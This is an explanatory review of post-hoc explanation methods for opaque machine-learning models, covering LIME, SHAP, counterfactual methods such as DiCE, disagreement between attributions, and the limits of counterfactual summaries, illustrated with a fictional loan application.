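# Limitations of post-hoc explanations of opaque models, and how far combined attribution and counterfactual methods address them

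## How attributions and counterfactuals are produced

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, produced after the model has been trained. It is usually produced from outside the model, by sending it inputs and examining the outputs. People use such explanations when a model is opaque (a "black box"), meaning that its computation is too complex for a person to follow. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, follow the usual classification, in which linear regressions, decision trees and rule sets are readable, while random forests, support vector machines and neural networks are opaque. Seeing an opaque model's code helps little, because even a small model can have too many parameters to follow. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell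 (2017) trained a small neural network on three facts about law students, and it had 941 weights.

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over many inputs, and a local explanation describes one prediction. Most well-known methods are local, because a description of a whole complex model tends to be either unreadable or inaccurate.

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan. The applicant earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000, is 29 and has been in the same job for two years. The bank's model turns these four facts into a score between 0 and 1. The bank lends at 0.5 or above, and this application scores 0.20. (The case is fictional, though the salary comes from an example by Wachter and colleagues.)

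An attribution gives each feature of the loan application a score for its contribution to the result, such as −0.45 for income and −0.15 for debts. A counterfactual is a changed version of the application that the same model would have accepted, such as the same application with an income of £39,000. The attribution roughly answers "why did they refuse me?" and the counterfactual "what would have got me the loan?" Mothilal and Tan (2020) point out in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

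### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME assumes that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear close to one input. It fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque one near that input, and presents the surrogate as the explanation. The method is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the opaque model's outputs.

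*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the default software processes a table of numbers. For the loan applicant, the steps would be as follows.

1. Cut each feature into bins, by default four, at the quartiles of the training data. The applicant's income might land in the lowest bin (below £32,000) and the debts in the highest (above £9,000).
2. Make up a few thousand people. For each feature of each person, pick a bin at random, then draw a value inside it from a truncated bell curve.
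3. Send every made-up person to the bank's model and record the score.
4. Weight each one by closeness to the applicant. The weight is $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where $m$ is the number of features that fall in a different bin from the applicant's and $\nu$ is a bandwidth that the user can set. With $\nu = 1$, a made-up person who differs only in the debt bin counts for 0.61, and one who differs in two bins for 0.37.
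5. Fit a linear equation that predicts the scores from a list of yes-or-no facts: same income bin as the applicant or not, same debt bin or not, and so on. People with larger weights pull harder on the fit.
6. Read off the coefficients. A coefficient of −0.25 on "income below £32,000" means that, in the fitted equation, being in that income band lowers the score by 0.25.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the general recipe as

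$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $x$ is the case to explain, $f$ the opaque model, $g$ a candidate surrogate, $z$ a made-up input, $z'$ its yes-or-no version and $\pi_x(z)$ its weight. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, is a penalty on complexity, such as a cap on the number of features with a nonzero coefficient.

The method can reveal problems that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so a classifier that relies on such words can't be trusted elsewhere.

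Garreau and von Luxburg proved that if the opaque model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But they also found that LIME produces misleading artefacts for tree-type models, and that some choices of bandwidth make a coefficient vanish. The explanation also depends only on which bins the applicant falls into, so it stays the same as income varies below £32,000 but can change completely at £32,001.

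### Shapley values and SHAP

The other standard attribution borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on it. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The score of feature $i$ is

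$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $n$ is their number. $S$ ranges over every subset of $F$ that excludes $i$, including the empty set. $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change in output from also learning feature $i$. The fraction in front weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all features are added one at a time in random order.

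The difficult term is $v(S)$, because a loan model has no setting for "income unknown". SHAP handles this with a background dataset, a collection of other inputs to compare the case with. To compute $v(S)$, it keeps the applicant's own values for the features in $S$, fills in the rest from a person in the background dataset, and queries the model. It repeats this for every other person in the dataset and averages the outputs. The SHAP software documentation describes a "missing" feature in the same way. The background is commonly the training set, often reduced to a sample because the full set is too large to use, according to *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022).

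The sum is short enough to do by hand if the background dataset holds one person. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this as the single-reference case. Let that person earn £45,000 and owe £4,000, and let age and time in the job match the applicant's. Those two features then make no difference and score zero, which leaves income and debts. Four queries to the model cover everything:

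| Features known | Income sent to the model | Debts sent to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | £45,000 | £4,000 | 0.80 |
| income | £30,000 | £4,000 | 0.40 |
| debts | £45,000 | £12,000 | 0.70 |
| both | £30,000 | £12,000 | 0.20 |

With two features, each bracket has a weight of one half. For income, the brackets are the change when income is added first (0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40) and the change when it is added after debts (0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50), which average to −0.45. For debts, the changes are −0.10 and −0.20, which average to −0.15. The two scores sum to −0.60, the difference between the applicant's 0.20 and the other person's 0.80. With a larger background dataset, one would repeat this for each person in it and average the results, so the applicant's scores depend on which people the dataset includes.

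The scores add up to the gap, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They showed that only one additive attribution has this property along with two others: a missing feature gets no score, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's scores don't in general meet these conditions, because its weights are chosen by rules of thumb. The proof takes $v$ as given, though, and doesn't specify how to fill in a missing feature. Lundberg and Lee defined $v$ as the expected output given the known features, and got to the simpler way of filling in by assuming that features are independent, which they often aren't. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) notes that the usual calculation gives weight to combinations that may be impossible. For instance, a 29-year-old could be given a background customer's thirty years in the job.

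Exact calculation takes much more computation as features are added, because the number of groups doubles with each one. Twelve features make 4,096 groups. KernelSHAP, the version that works for any model, tries only a sample of groups and finds the scores by weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the answer approaches the Shapley values. With four features, for example, groups of one or three get a weight of 1/4 and groups of two get 1/8. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used 1,500 sampled groups and 40 background rows on census data with twelve features, and each explanation took about two and a half seconds. LIME and KernelSHAP both sample at random, so a second run on the same case gives somewhat different numbers. At Patel's settings, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP.

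### One counterfactual, then several

Counterfactuals need no surrogate and no missing features. The task is to find an input that gets a different result and is as close as possible to the original. Wachter and colleagues wrote it as a loss to minimise:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the application, $x'$ the changed version and $y'$ the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises $x'$ for missing the wanted output, and $d$ penalises it for straying from the original. In practice one starts from a random $x'$, adjusts it step by step to lower the loss, raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

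$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

in which $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ typically varies from person to person. A change then counts as large or small relative to the ordinary spread of that feature.

Suppose the MAD is £9,000 for income and £3,000 for debts, the target output is 0.5, and the model's output changes evenly between the four points in the table. Raising income to £39,000 brings the score to 0.5 at a distance of 1. Raising it to £36,000 and cutting debts to £6,000 gives 0.52, but at a distance of 0.67 + 2 = 2.67. The search would therefore return the change in income alone. This distance measure favours changing few features, which makes the result easier to explain.

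The choice of distance can affect whether a counterfactual is realistic. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would bring a student's predicted law-school grade to the average. With plain squared distance, the search in one case proposed an earlier grade-point average of −1.6. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so changes that were large for a grade average added little to the distance. Dividing by each feature's spread gave proposed averages between 2.6 and 3.5. The search also proposed fractional and negative values for race, which was coded as 0 or 1, until they restricted it to those two values.

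One counterfactual may be of no use to the person who gets it, if a pay rise is out of the question for instance. Wachter and colleagues already suggested offering several, by keeping the different solutions that different random starts lead to. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for a set of $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ at once and rewards them for being unlike each other:

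$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\ \frac1k\sum_{i}\mathrm{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i \mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

The first two terms serve the same purposes as before. The loss on the output, yloss, drops to zero once a counterfactual is safely past the threshold, so it doesn't push the counterfactual on to extreme values. The new term is the determinant of $K$, a matrix of the similarities between each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals it equals $1-1/(1+\mathrm{dist})^2$, which is zero if they are identical and approaches one as they move apart. DiCE averages the distance over features, so for the loan (counting only income and debts) the pair "earn £39,000" and "earn £40,000" scores 0.10. Replacing the second with "earn £36,000 and owe £6,000" raises the score to 0.79. Mothilal and colleagues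 set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 1. After the search, a clean-up step restores numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, for as long as the result holds.

The method was tested on 500 cases from each of four datasets, covering income, bail and two kinds of credit. Nearly all the counterfactuals changed the neural network's decision, even when ten were generated at a time. On one of the loan datasets, sets of ten were up to eleven times as diverse in their numerical features as those from simpler methods. However, more diverse sets lie further from the original case.

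### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Five properties come up in nearly every paper. The definitions here follow *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023), an article on a software package of that name.

- *Validity*: the model really does give the changed input the wanted result. For the applicant, that is a score of at least 0.5.
- *Proximity*: the changed input is close to the original. One common measure divides each numerical change by the feature's full range, counts any change of category as 1, and averages over the features. If incomes in the data span £90,000, a rise of £9,000 is 0.1 on one feature out of four, or 0.025.
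- *Sparsity*: few features change. The pay rise changes one.
- *Plausibility*: the changed input resembles real data, for instance by lying near actual customers in the training set.
- *Actionability*: the changes are ones a person could make. Income can go up, but age can't go down.

These criteria sometimes conflict. Sparse counterfactuals tend to be close to the original input, but Dandl and colleagues point out that very close inputs also tend to get similar predictions, which threatens validity. Counterfactuals can also easily be implausible. In *PACE* (2026), a comparison over 1,000 test cases, DiCE scored 0.742 for validity but only 0.042 for plausibility, which in that study meant obeying a set of feasibility rules for the domain. Random search scored similarly, at 0.778 and 0.027. DiCE's validity score in this study is well below what Mothilal and colleagues got, so validity must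 depend a good deal on the model and the data. Counterfactuals can also fail to be actionable. In one of DiCE's own published examples, a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education would need to be a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree to get a prediction of high income. Users can prevent this by telling the software which features to hold fixed, but only if they think to do so.

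These methods all date from 2016 to 2020 and remain the usual baselines. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) compares its explanations with those of LIME and KernelSHAP. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) includes DiCE and the Wachter method in its comparisons. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses DiCE as a standard method for recourse, the search for changes a person could make to get the result they want. Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers of tabular data, often about credit or income.

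Critics of these methods repeatedly raise three limitations. Attributions are, in Watson's words, "insensitive to context". A score of −0.45 for income, for example, is given without the other feature values, or the comparison, for which it holds. Attributions also vary by method, and Mothilal and Tan found that LIME and SHAP often rank the same features differently. Counterfactuals are hard to summarise because each one marks a single point across the decision boundary (the line where the model's answer changes), and even a large set of them doesn't provide a general account of the model.

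## The view that attributions disagree because they answer different questions

Two explanation methods applied to the same refused loan may name different features as the main reason. Many attribution researchers conclude that the methods computed different quantities and that each result can be right for the quantity it measures, so the disagreement does not mean that one of them is wrong. On this view, attributions need better labels, and people should compare two sets of scores only if both measure the same thing.

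On this view, context insensitivity and disagreement are largely the same problem. When a score is reported without the comparison behind it, it looks like a fact about the feature alone, so two scores based on different comparisons can seem to contradict each other.

### One score per feature

Changing the background case can change a feature's Shapley score from 0 to 1, even when the model and input stay the same. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, at the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. Against a background case of $(0,0)$, adding either feature first leaves the product at zero, and adding the other then brings it to 1. Each feature comes last in half of the orderings, so the scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$. Against $(0,1)$, only the first feature differs from the background, so it gets all the credit and the scores are $(1, 0)$. Against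 $(1,0)$, they are $(0, 1)$.

The scores in the loan example also depend on which customer the applicant is compared with. Against a customer with an income of £45,000 and debts of £4,000, the applicant's income scored −0.45 and the debts −0.15. Against someone who earns £45,000 but owes the same £12,000 as the applicant, income scores −0.50 and debts score 0. Against someone with the applicant's income and debts of £4,000, income scores 0 and debts −0.20. A refusal letter that gave only "debts: 0" would wrongly suggest that the model ignores debts.

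Naming the background solves only part of the problem, because a single score also hides how a feature's effect depends on the other features. Three models that behave quite differently get the same scores at $(1,1)$ against $(0,0)$:

| Model | Output at (1,1) | Output if $x_1$ falls to 0 | Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| product, $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| average, $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
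| larger of the two, $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

Someone who learns that $x_1$ scores 0.5 may expect the output to fall by 0.5 without it. That is correct only for the average.

One remedy is to score pairs of features as well. The Shapley–Taylor index, one of several methods that do this, distinguishes the three models. In the product model, it gives the pair a score of 1 and each single feature 0. In the average model, the pair gets 0 and each feature 0.5. In the model that returns the larger of the two features, the pair gets −1 and each feature 1. But a model with twelve features has 66 pairs, and larger groups of features can interact too.

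### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

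The interviewees had fairly specific criteria for disagreement. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable. Instead they compared the top-ranked features (usually the first five or ten), their order and their signs. One interviewee recalled two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

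$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a,E_b,k)=\frac{|\,\text{top}(E_a,k)\cap \text{top}(E_b,k)\,|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Suppose LIME ranks the applicant's features as income, debts, age, and SHAP ranks them as debts, income, time in the job. With $k=3$, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. Sign agreement and signed rank agreement also depend on the direction of each feature's effect. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare the order of the features the user selects.

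They applied the measures to six explanation methods, four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across types of model and data. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

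Disagreement is common, and practitioners have no agreed way to settle it. The measures of disagreement only compare explanations with each other, so they cannot show that a particular explanation is wrong. Two explanations can also agree and both be wrong. Judging whether a disagreement matters requires knowing its cause.

### Disagreement between methods

Different methods can measure different things about the same model. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$. The curve rises steeply from zero and has almost flattened out by 1. A gradient method, which scores a feature by the slope of the output at the input itself, gives 0.03. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope from a reference value of 0 to the input, gives 0.99. The slope is the right number for finding out whether slightly more of $x$ would change the output, and the sum is the right one for finding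 out how much the output has risen since $x$ was zero.

Attribution methods can produce such conflicts even for a linear model. In that case, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant of average age therefore scores zero for age, however large the weight, while a gradient method reports the weight itself.

Two methods that both compute Shapley values can still differ in how they fill in missing features. The usual calculation ignores the known features when it fills in the rest, whereas a "conditional" calculation averages only over people who share the known values. When features correlate strongly, the two can give very different scores. Sarpong and Commey describe an unresolved dispute about which is better. Janzing and colleagues favour the usual calculation for almost all purposes, arguing that the conditional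 one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues favour the conditional one for risk management because the usual one creates unrealistic combinations of features.

### Disagreement between settings of one method

A single method can also give conflicting results. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a neural network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images, so their evidence is about images, not tabular data. The method replaces one patch of the image, runs the network again, and records how the predicted probability of water changes in the rest of the area that the network had marked as water. The patch counts as evidence for water if the probability falls and as evidence against it if the probability rises.

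Schlegel and Hänsch varied the patch's size (8, 32 or 128 pixels across), shape and replacement. They replaced it with the lowest value in the image, the average value of dry land, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, or its own pixels shuffled.

Replacing parts of the image with the lowest value made dry land the main evidence in every type of scene. This happened because water looks dark on radar, so replacing part of a field with the darkest value makes it look like a pond. With the land average, the result depended on the scene, and areas of water counted as evidence for water in two of five groups of images and against it in the other three. With shuffled pixels, the shorelines stood out.

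Even if each map answers its own question, the answer may be wrong. Schlegel and Hänsch also tested the maps on 44 images by deleting regions in order of importance and measuring the overlap between the water the network found and the true water area, where 1 is perfect. If a map correctly identifies what the network relies on, the overlap should drop early. With the lowest-value maps, it started near 0.8 and declined slowly. In two groups of images with little water, it dropped sharply only after 85–95% of the most relevant regions had been deleted. The land-average maps did better in the two groups where they marked water as supporting evidence, with the overlap falling to about 0.3 within the first 10% of deletions in one group and 30% in the other. In the remaining three groups, the drop also came late.

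Some settings therefore produced maps that poorly reflected what the network relied on, and labelling the maps with their settings wouldn't have made them better. But the test also depends on its settings. When Schlegel and Hänsch first tried to delete regions by adding noise, the network classified the noisy regions as water, so they instead replaced water with the land average and land with the water average. The test may favour the land-average maps, since these also rest on replacing water with the land average.

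### Disagreement between equally accurate models

The same explanation method can give different results for models that fit the same data about equally well. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 tabular datasets from fields including credit, medicine and physics. Four combine decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth is a linear model, logistic regression. The comparison covered only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total. For each case, Thackshanaramana computed SHAP scores and correlated the feature rankings of every pair of models, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

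The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, the main feature behind XGBoost's high-risk ratings was prior convictions, while the logistic regression's was age. In a census dataset, both models made the same income prediction for each of 200 people, but their lists of top three features differed for 99.5% of them. Sex was regularly on the logistic regression's list but not on XGBoost's, so the result of an audit for sex discrimination could depend on which model the auditor examined.

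Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions between features. A linear model can't represent them, so a feature's SHAP score depends only on that feature's own value, whereas in a tree model it can also depend on other features' values. Thackshanaramana gives a proof that more data won't remove the gap if the true pattern contains an interaction.

There are several reasons to think that the figures overstate the effect:

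- The tree models got their scores from TreeSHAP, a fast exact version for trees, and the logistic regression got its scores from KernelSHAP. TreeSHAP comes in two variants that treat missing features differently, and only one of them matches KernelSHAP's default.
- The models weren't quite equally accurate. The logistic regression averaged 79.2% and XGBoost 82.7%.
- Two models that predict the same class may still output different probabilities, for example 0.51 and 0.99.
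- With LIME in place of SHAP, on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

A further experiment trained both models in each pair on identical data. XGBoost's rankings correlated at 0.369 with the logistic regression's, and at exactly 1.000 with those of XGBoost trained from a different random seed. The second figure is weak evidence that models of the same type agree more, because XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so the seeds probably produced the same model. Neural networks also give little support, since pairs of them averaged 0.552, hardly more than the 0.525 between linear and tree models in the same experiment.

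Still, some disagreement between attributions for different models is real, and defenders of attribution can easily accept it, because correct explanations should differ when the models work differently. Only one model refused the loan applicant, so the applicant needs the explanation of that model. Its attribution scores should not be read as facts about borrowers in general.

For a bank that hasn't yet chosen a model, Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlations between the candidate models' explanations for each case. If the average is above 0.7, the bank could report the explanation with confidence, but below 0.5 it shouldn't treat any single explanation as definitive. When Thackshanaramana computed the average from four models, the fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time in cases above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time in cases below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets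 as this test, so they may not carry over to others.

### Checking that two methods compute the same thing

Sarpong and Commey describe the remedy in the most detail. They argue that every attribution rests on assumptions, which they sort into five choices: how to represent a missing feature, what to compare the input with, what path to follow from the comparison to the input, which nearby inputs to sample, and how to pass credit backwards through the layers of a neural network. No single method involves all five. They recommend the following checks before anyone reports that two methods disagree.

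1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare how they treat missing features and which background they use.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if everything so far matches.

At their usual settings, LIME and SHAP would fail the first check on the loan, because LIME scores the applicant's income band and SHAP scores the income itself. The difference between LIME and SHAP attributions, the best-known disagreement in the field, would therefore not count as a disagreement.

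Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for published studies. It covers the model and output, the features, the background, the treatment of missing features, the sampling, the method's mathematical properties and its approximation error. The remaining items cover evidence on whether the scores change when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised, how the scores perform on tests of fidelity and stability, and which known failures might apply.

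In their one-paragraph worked example for a credit model, they specify TreeSHAP scores for the probability of default, with 14 features and 1,000 background records from the training data. They also warn that income has a correlation of 0.71 with the debt-to-income ratio, so the scores understate the joint effect of the two. An analyst could reproduce the scores from this description and would know to interpret the income score cautiously.

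### Finding regions where methods agree

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, look for parts of the input space where the choice of method makes little difference. They trace disagreement to two causes: methods divide up interactions differently, and they treat dependent features differently. Without interactions or dependence, the methods they consider give the same scores. GRANITE therefore splits the input space into regions, much as a decision tree does, and chooses the splits that bring two given methods closest together:

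$$\min_{\Omega_1,\dots,\Omega_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in\Omega_k}\Bigl[\sum_i \ell\bigl(\phi_1(i)-\phi_2(i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\Omega_k$ is a region, and $\phi_1(i)$ and $\phi_2(i)$ are the two methods' scores for feature $i$, computed with a background from that region only. The function $\ell$ measures the size of the difference, for instance by squaring it.

Their example is the model $3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$, where $X_1$ averages zero, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. For a case with $X_1=1$ and $X_2=1$, a method that scores $X_1$ by its effect when nothing else is known gives 0, because the effect is +3 for half the population and −3 for the other half. A method that scores $X_1$ by its effect when everything else is known gives 3, and the Shapley value is the midpoint, 1.5. If the data are split by $X_2$, the first term becomes $3X_1$ among cases with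 $X_2=1$, and all three methods give 3.

Splitting the cases by $X_3$ deals with dependence in a similar way. $X_4$ varies around the value of $X_3$, with a standard deviation of 1. For a case with $X_4=2$, the usual way of filling in missing features gives $X_4$ a score of 4 when no other feature is known. The conditional way gives 4.96, because a high $X_4$ also makes $X_3=1$ more likely. Among cases with $X_3=1$, $X_4$ gives no further information about $X_3$, so both ways give 2.

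The agreed score of 2 is lower than both earlier scores because the case is now compared with others whose $X_4$ averages 1 instead of 0. The Shapley score for $X_2$ also falls, from 1.5 over the whole space to 0 within the region $X_2=1$, because every case there has the same value of $X_2$. The region's definition now captures the influence of $X_2$, so a reader who sees only the scores would miss it.

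But a GRANITE score read together with its region partly addresses the complaint about context. For example, "Among cases with $X_2=1$, $X_1$ scores 3" specifies the value of $X_2$ for which the score holds. This works best when the interacting feature has few values. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Cutting one of them into $k$ equal slices divides the typical disagreement by $k$, so reducing it to a tenth takes ten regions. Herbinger and colleagues want regions to be few and easy to describe, so they must accept some disagreement in such cases.

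Other researchers produce agreement more directly. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train the model so that explanation methods agree about it, and let the developer set how much agreement to aim for. This requires training a new model, so it can't explain one already in use. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, combine the feature rankings from several neural network explanation methods into a single ranking. If the methods measure different things, however, it is hard to say what the combined ranking measures.

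### What remains when the settings match

Two Shapley methods that share the same output, features, background and treatment of missing features will give the same numbers if both run long enough to remove sampling error. LIME will match them only if it adopts KernelSHAP's weights and treatment of features, which would make it KernelSHAP. The claim that disagreement comes from the settings is therefore close to true by definition. It would be useful to know how much of the disagreement that practitioners encounter would disappear if they matched the settings, but Sarpong and Commey's paper is a survey and doesn't measure this.

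They also overstate their case when they say that disagreement between methods with different settings "reflects the choices, not the model". Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods treat missing features alike, any difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interaction terms. If one such method gives $X_1$ a score of 0 and another gives it 3, then (leaving sampling error aside) $X_1$ must interact with another feature. A practitioner who dismissed the disagreement as a difference in settings would miss this fact about the model, and with it the evidence that one score per feature is not enough.

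Agreement between methods also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is informative. Exact Shapley methods with matching settings would agree perfectly with each other on models that output the product, the average or the larger of two features, but their scores wouldn't show what would happen to the output if $x_1$ changed.

A bank also has to choose the settings for an attribution. It could compare the applicant with all its customers, with those it accepted, or with accepted customers who resemble the applicant. All three comparisons are legitimate, and a checklist only requires the bank to state which one it made. One proposal is to use counterfactuals as the background dataset, which ties the comparison to the decision the applicant wants. Some limits hold whatever the settings, according to the impossibility theorems that critics of post-hoc explanation rely on.

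### Whether a lay reader could use the result

There is little evidence on whether someone like the loan applicant could use a score that comes with its settings. The closest is a small evaluation in *XALIGN* by Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), who built an interface that displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores for a random forest side by side, together with rules extracted from the forest. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for spotting influential features and avoiding too much trust in a prediction. The one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble connecting the rules to the scores. Three people are too few to settle the question, and none was a lay reader. But if most data scientists can't resolve a disagreement between methods, as Krishna and colleagues found, a technical label probably won't help an applicant much.

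Some settings are easier to put into words than others. An applicant could probably follow "compared with a customer who earns £45,000 and owes £4,000, your income lowered your score by 0.45 and your debts lowered it by 0.15". A comparison with 1,000 records from the training data is more representative but much harder to picture.

The applicant may take even the readable version to mean that earning £45,000 would raise the score by 0.45, but if the debts stayed the same, the increase would be 0.50. Although this error is small, in the product model, changing a feature with an attribution score of 0.5 changes the output by 1. Sarpong and Commey note that published applied papers have also mistaken attribution scores for the effect of changing a feature. Finding the effect of a higher income requires running the model with that income, as counterfactual methods do.

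## The view that counterfactuals can be summarised without attributions

The counterfactual for one loan applicant gives little information about other applicants. To learn how its model treats refused applicants in general, a bank would need thousands of counterfactuals and a way to interpret them. Several research groups think counterfactual methods can do this without attributions. They compute a counterfactual summary, a small set of changes or rules that alters the result for many people.

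Summaries of counterfactuals are mainly intended for people who check a model before it goes into service. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, wanted a loan manager to be able to see, for example, whether foreign workers have to change more than other applicants to get a loan. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022), in *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that one person's counterfactual may give no sign of bias even when the model is biased overall.

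Summaries of counterfactuals have no single agreed form. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, derived five types of counterfactual from formal requirements, some local and some global, and noted that nobody had studied the global ones systematically.

### Weaknesses of single counterfactuals

A summary can inherit the weaknesses of the counterfactuals behind it. One is that a case usually has many counterfactuals, and which is closest depends on how distance is measured. Raising the loan applicant's income to £39,000 was a smaller change than raising it to £36,000 and cutting debts to £6,000, when measured relative to each feature's ordinary spread. The combined change is smaller when measured as straight-line distance in pounds (£8,485 against £9,000). *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) notes that it is often unclear which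 counterfactuals to show, or how many.

The smallest change may not be the most useful one either. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), someone contesting a decision should be able to rely on a larger change if it involves a feature the decision-maker had no right to use. But the number of counterfactuals needed grows exponentially with the number of suspect features, and ten features can change in 1,023 combinations.

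The share of features that a counterfactual changes also depends on the method. *FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) compared several methods on six tabular datasets. Its own method changed 29% of the numerical features, while the best of the others changed 89%.

Some counterfactuals have no connection to real data. A classifier labels every input, even in regions where it had no training data, and it may accept small pockets of inputs there by accident. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. They also present a test for unjustified counterfactuals near a given case.

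1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in the other class, and draw a ball around the original case that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points inside the ball and keep those that the model puts in the other class.
3. Link any two points that are less than a small distance apart. Points that connect to the training case through a chain of links are justified.
4. For the remaining groups of points, widen the search to the next nearest training case, and so on. A group that stops growing before it connects to any training case is unjustified.

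Laugel and colleagues ran the test on four datasets with random forests, and on one of them also with a support vector machine. Between 29% and 81% of the test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. They then tried three existing methods on the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Of the resulting counterfactuals, 63–83% were justified on two small, simple datasets and 84–100% on data about housing and reoffending. The methods therefore avoided most of the pockets in the more realistic data, even in the riskiest cases.

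An unjustified counterfactual is still valid, because the model accepts it. Someone who only wants to describe the model could count the pocket it lies in as a fact about the model. But relying on it is risky for an applicant, because the pocket is accidental and might disappear when the bank retrains the model.

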